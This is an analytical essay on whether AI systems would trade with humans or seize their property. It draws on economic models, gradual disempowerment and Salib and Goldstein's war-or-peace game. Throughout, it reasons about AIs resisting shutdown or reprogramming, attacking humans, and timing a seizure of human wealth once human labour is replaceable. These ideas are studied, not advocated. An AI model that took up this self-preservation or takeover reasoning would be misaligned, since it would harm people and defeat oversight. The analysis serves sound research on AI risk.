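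His slump happens because income moves to people who spend little of it. Cancelling human claims would move income from owners to AIs, so it would cause a lasting fall in demand only if AIs spent less of it than the owners did. An AI that wanted more chips and power stations would probably spend more.

The AIs could also withstand a fairly deep slump. They had 70 units a year before the seizure, so they would be worse off as a group only if output fell below 70. If it fell to 52, as in Imas's first version, they would lose 18 units that year but gain 30 in the first normal year. They could avoid most of the disruption by cancelling the claims over several years while they converted the factories.

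Human spending can even hold an economy back. In "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff and two colleagues, young people save out of their wages, and old people spend everything before they die. Better software at first raises wages, but eventually so much old code accumulates that few people are needed to write more. Wages then fall, the young save less, and the economy runs short of equipment. In a simulation that Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and later falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, with 65 per cent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same software leaves people permanently better off. AIs that took old people's savings and reinvested them would relieve the shortage of equipment.

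### AIs that want customers

Some AIs would lose even in the long run. An AI that owned cruise ships, or had spent years learning to run hospitals, might never earn as much from anything else. Such AIs would have a selfish reason to oppose a seizure of human property, and if there were many of them, they might prevent it. But a cruise company needs passengers who can pay, wherever their money comes from. If AIs took all human property and gave everyone an allowance, the company could stay in business. It might even do better if the allowance went to people who had been too poor to travel.

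An AI might also want to serve people because its makers trained it to, but that desire would protect people who owned nothing just as much as shareholders. An AI that only wanted to make as many sales as possible could sell to other AIs.

AIs might instead want so little that they had no use for the extra 30 units. Imas describes an island where machines can catch fish and pick coconuts without workers. Its ten owners each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so they use 200 of the 10,000 units the machines could produce. If AIs were as easily satisfied as the owners, they would gain nothing by robbing people. If human customers disappeared, the AIs' machines would stand idle but the AIs would be no poorer, so they would have no reason to protect those customers from anyone else.

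### Economies without human buyers

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, is the best-known description of an economy without human customers. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. Machines then replace the company's inventor, workers and chief executive. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing but no longer benefits anybody.

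Alexander gives a simplified example with two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each buys what the other sells, so they could keep expanding without any other customers.

He then gives reasons to doubt that such an economy would arise. The first companies have to sell to people, and later companies sell to earlier ones, so all of them ultimately serve human wants unless a closed loop forms by accident. People also put up the original capital, which makes them the "stockholders of last resort". Someone could create an AI with wants of its own, such as supporting research in mathematics, but it would influence the economy only in proportion to the money it held.

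These are good reasons to expect that an economy started by people will keep serving them while their property is secure. They don't show that the economy would stop running if people lost their property, because the steel and robot companies could trade with each other whoever owned them. The economy wouldn't need people to keep saving either, since whoever took their capital could reinvest the returns. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI workers can pay for further automation without savings from human wages.

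Accidents may also be more likely than Alexander suggests. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. This happens even though nobody in the model wants a closed loop or seizes anything. The result depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants, so better inspection might prevent it.

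Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition between firms. He assumes that governments hardly interfere with markets and that firms grow mainly by reinvesting their earnings. A firm that pays less to workers, shareholders and the state can reinvest more, so the firms that pay people least eventually take over. If humans receive no profits and at most minimal wages, almost all remaining demand is firms' demand for new equipment. Pueyo calls the role of rentiers, who live on such firms' profits, "parasitic". He says that parasites in nature often die but their species survive by breeding quickly, which rentiers could not do. He therefore expects profits paid to humans to be unstable.

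This pressure could be strong. Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays half its earnings to shareholders and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the second firm is about ten times as large as the first. But shareholders who reinvested their dividends would also see their wealth grow by 10 per cent a year, and would fall behind only to the extent that they consumed some of it. Existing companies pay dividends because shareholders can replace the directors, so Pueyo's firms would have to escape their owners' control before they could reinvest everything against their owners' wishes.

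### Whose money do AI agents spend?

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, which gives firms a strong reason to produce what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect consumers' influence to weaken as AIs replace human workers and make more economic decisions. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while directing less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to pay even for necessities.

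In the example, the economy might grow tenfold, to 1,000 units, while human claims doubled to 60. People would be twice as rich but would buy only 6 per cent of output instead of 30. Fewer AIs would then depend on human customers, so fewer would have a reason to defend them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, these might stay low, and governments could tax them heavily. Human owners would then remain the main customers, and firms would keep serving them. This reasonably answers the claim that people would lose their influence through ordinary trade. But the argument fails if AIs could ignore property rights, since they could ignore the tax as well.

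The same reply mentions that human influence could also weaken if AIs did people's shopping badly. Hadfield and Koh call an AI that recommends or buys things for someone a "proxy consumer". If many such AIs made the same mistakes, or somebody manipulated them, prices would no longer reflect what people want, even though the AIs would still be spending their users' money.

So far AI agents usually spend someone else's money, because the law does not let them own any. When a company's AI buys computing power to do its work, the company bears the cost, as it does for a delivery van's petrol. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines AIs earning digital currency and spending it on energy, memory and processing power to do their jobs better. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a technical basis for this, in which agents would have their own digital wallets and identities that do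 not depend on any human operator. It presents this as a vision, not as current practice.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments with AI agents that needed energy to keep running and had limited resources, but no instructions to trade. The agents still produced things of value, exchanged resources, supported one another for a time and negotiated over access to opportunities. Because the researchers built in the need for energy, the experiments are weak evidence that AIs outside the laboratory want anything for themselves. But the results suggest that AIs with even one continuing need could become one another's customers without being told to.

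## Could humans still supply something AIs cannot replace?

AIs could manage without human customers by trading with one another, but at the end of 2026 they still needed people to repair data centres, run power grids and chip factories, and direct the research that produces new AI models. Many owners of capital have jobs themselves, and those who live on dividends belong to a society whose workers AIs need.

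### What people still do

Programming at Anthropic shows how fast the human share of a job can shrink. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company put into use. In September 2026 it wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that the figure comes from the company's own records.

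Anthropic's staff still grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. So far, people and AI have complemented each other there, but people account for a falling share of the company's inputs. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly payroll (excluding shares given to staff) in April 2026.

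Deciding what to research is harder to automate than writing code. According to gentic.news's summary of an Anthropic report, the best Claude model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic put that share at under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings.

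The best outside check on such claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, something the model did not supply, such as computing power or human judgement, must have limited the overall speed-up.

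METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be able to build its own successor in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of such warnings from a company that had listed its shares eleven days earlier. But the company's prospectus contains a similar warning, and the post accepts that false statements there carry legal risk.

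Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a report published in November, and workers had lost jobs to automation at only two of them, according to a Japanese article from HeadTopics. About two thirds had cut hiring because of AI, so people may lose their place in the economy mainly through reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

Robots lag behind software. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. It still failed once in every 25 attempts, so somebody has to stay nearby. Sorting parts is also much easier than repairing a substation.

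### The most an AI would pay

An AI could gain by leaving some jobs to people even if it did every job better than they did. In a forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of chips. It can use each chip to find primes or to pilot a robot. The figures below are invented.

| In one hour | Primes found | Server racks cleaned |
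|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1,000 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 2 |

The AI gives up 100 primes for every rack it cleans itself, while the person gives up half a prime. The AI therefore gains by hiring her for less than 100 primes per rack, or 200 primes an hour. If it became ten times better at finding primes and no better at cleaning, an hour of her work would be worth up to 2,000 primes to the AI.

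This works only while chips are scarce. A chip cleans five times as fast as the person. The AI can replace an hour of her work with 12 minutes of a chip's time, so it will not pay her more than those 12 minutes cost. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the most she can earn is 40 cents an hour, ignoring the cost of the robot. That maximum would fall if more chips lowered the rent or a better robot cleaned faster.

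Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from a trade, but the gain may not be enough to live on. Suppose the best service a woman can offer is worth 3 units a year to an AI, and the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth 10 to it. If she owns them and the AI respects her title, she can live on her land and earn up to 3 more. If she rents them, the AI can outbid her, and she can't live on her wage. If she owns them but the AI can take them, it gains 10 by seizing them and loses her service, worth 3, for a net gain of 7.

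Human upkeep could be expensive by an AI's standards. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size would produce roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten of today's AI chips. To keep the land that feeds her in an open market, a person would have to earn about as much as those chips would, minus the cost of the chips and panels. AIs would probably use deserts first, so this would matter only once cheaper sites ran short.

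Horses have already been through something similar. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that employers would still have used the displaced horses at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. Unlike horses, human owners would have land and shares to live on, but the value of their work would not be enough to stop AIs from taking that property.

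### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use trade to explain how humans and AIs might avoid a war. Under today's law, an AI is its maker's property. If the maker could have an AI that shares 80 per cent of its aims, it will want to shut down or reprogram one that shares only 40 per cent. The AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

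| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI expects peace, it gets 4 instead of 3 by attacking. If it expects an attack, it gets 1 instead of 0 by fighting back.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would do little good, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew stronger. A contract never to attack would be no better, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Rights to contract, own property and sue would let both sides make many small bargains. For example, a person might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer.

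War would end all such bargains. If future trade is worth G to each side, mutual peace is worth 3 + G, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner when

3 + G ≥ 4.

Trade worth 0.2 a year to an AI with d = 0.9 adds up to 2, which is enough. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side also has to trust the other to stay peaceful.

If humans have nothing to sell, G is zero and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. But they leave out AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which are the kind idle owners would face. Such AIs, they say, may neither need anything from people nor risk anything by attacking them.

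The example of a bargain also shows why owning things protects people less than working does. An idle owner could supply computing power, but an AI that won a war would get the chips anyway. Only things that a war would destroy, such as people's future work, add to G.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disagrees with them about the reason. She thinks the trade fails because people cannot tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing insects off crops or carrying glue to tiny cracks. She guesses that a colony of a million would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day, and that for this it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost about $35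 an hour. People could not get this work by force, because attacking the colony would yield only dirt and crumbs.

AIs and humans can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply to them. Grace adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which may be easier for the stronger party than killing it. But this would help a landowner only a little, because an AI that wanted her land would pay her no more to leave than it would cost to evict her, and a strong AI could evict her cheaply.

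Grace also concedes that ants can do things people cannot, whereas AIs will probably one day be able to do everything people can. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans. But that day may come long after AIs become powerful, and people might remain useful in a number of small ways until then.

Her list of ants' talents includes controlling crop pests, which farmers have used ants to do since about 400 AD without any way to bargain with them. Almond growers in California depend on honeybees, but they pay the beekeepers. People have often owned or managed the animals whose work they valued. An AI that wanted a human service might likewise own or manage the people who provided it, unless they did the work much better willingly.

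### Building and repairing

As long as AIs depend on people for physical work, they need a very large number of people. A chip factory relies on suppliers in many countries, whose workers rely on farmers, drivers and doctors. AIs would also want most of these people to work willingly, because an unwilling engineer can do expensive damage.

Being hard to replace protects the people who do the work. A technician who maintains a turbine is hard to replace until robots learn her job, as medieval Jewish lenders were until Christians could compete with them. The turbine's owner is already easy to replace, and would benefit from the technician's protection only if technicians defended owners' property or AIs could not rob owners without losing technicians' help.

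A patient AI could also wait until robots replaced the technicians. If it expected that to take ten years, an AI with d = 0.99 would lose only about a tenth of the value of a permanent income by delaying its seizure. The need for human physical work could therefore delay a seizure without removing the reason for it.

### Human-made goods and care

Some goods are worth more because a person made them. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that buyers were more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because they felt that such products contained love. Buyers also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued art less when they believed an AI had made it.

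Alex Imas thinks tastes like these could support many jobs. As automation makes most goods cheap, richer buyers could spend more on things that remain scarce, including the work and attention of particular people. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), he and Kristóf Madarász found that people bid more for an object when the experimenters had barred randomly chosen others from bidding. Handmade goods could have a similar appeal because a potter can make only so many bowls, while an AI can copy a picture endlessly.

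The buyers in these experiments were human, as are the patients who want a human nurse. A service that only humans buy gives AIs no reason to spare the people who provide it. Those people's income also depends on the buyers keeping their property. A potter who sells her bowls to shareholders lives indirectly on their dividends, and she would lose that income if AIs took their shares.

AIs might acquire a taste for human work, perhaps by learning from human writing. They would then need willing artists, since few people do their best work under threat, but a few thousand might be enough. Collectors who value rarity can also gain when the supply shrinks. If AIs valued human art in the way Imas and Madarász describe, each AI collector might prefer that fewer people kept making it.

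### Knowing what people like

An AI trying to please people or sell to them would need to know what they like. AIs can learn much of this from what people have already written, but tastes change. Living people could supply newer information, and they would give better answers if they cooperated.

An AI would need to know what people prefer only if it still wanted to serve them, so this need could not be its original reason for keeping them. It would not need many people either. A random sample of n people measures the share who prefer one thing to another to within about 1/√n, so a thousand people give an answer accurate to about 3 percentage points, and ten thousand to about 1 point, even in a population of billions.

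### Minds as objects of study

AIs might want to study humans. An AI that expected to meet intelligent life elsewhere, for example, could learn from a species that evolved intelligence and built a civilisation. It could simulate people, but it would still need real ones to check the simulations. An AI interested in individual minds might need only a few volunteers. One that wanted to study cities or markets would need perhaps millions of people living fairly freely, though it could leave them much less property than they have now.

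In August 1911 a starving man appeared at a slaughterhouse near Oroville, California. Settlers had killed most of his people, the Yahi, and he was their last known survivor. Anthropologists from the University of California called him Ishi and gave him a home in their San Francisco museum, where he showed visitors how to make arrowheads, recorded songs and stories, and earned a wage as a janitor. The anthropologists treated him kindly, and they could have learned little of this without his cooperation. Ishi died of tuberculosis in 1916. His friend Alfred Kroeber tried to prevent an autopsy, but doctors performed one and removed Ishi's brain, which Kroeber later sent to the Smithsonian Institution. Scholars had valued Ishi because he was the last of the Yahi, but their interest did not get his people's land back.
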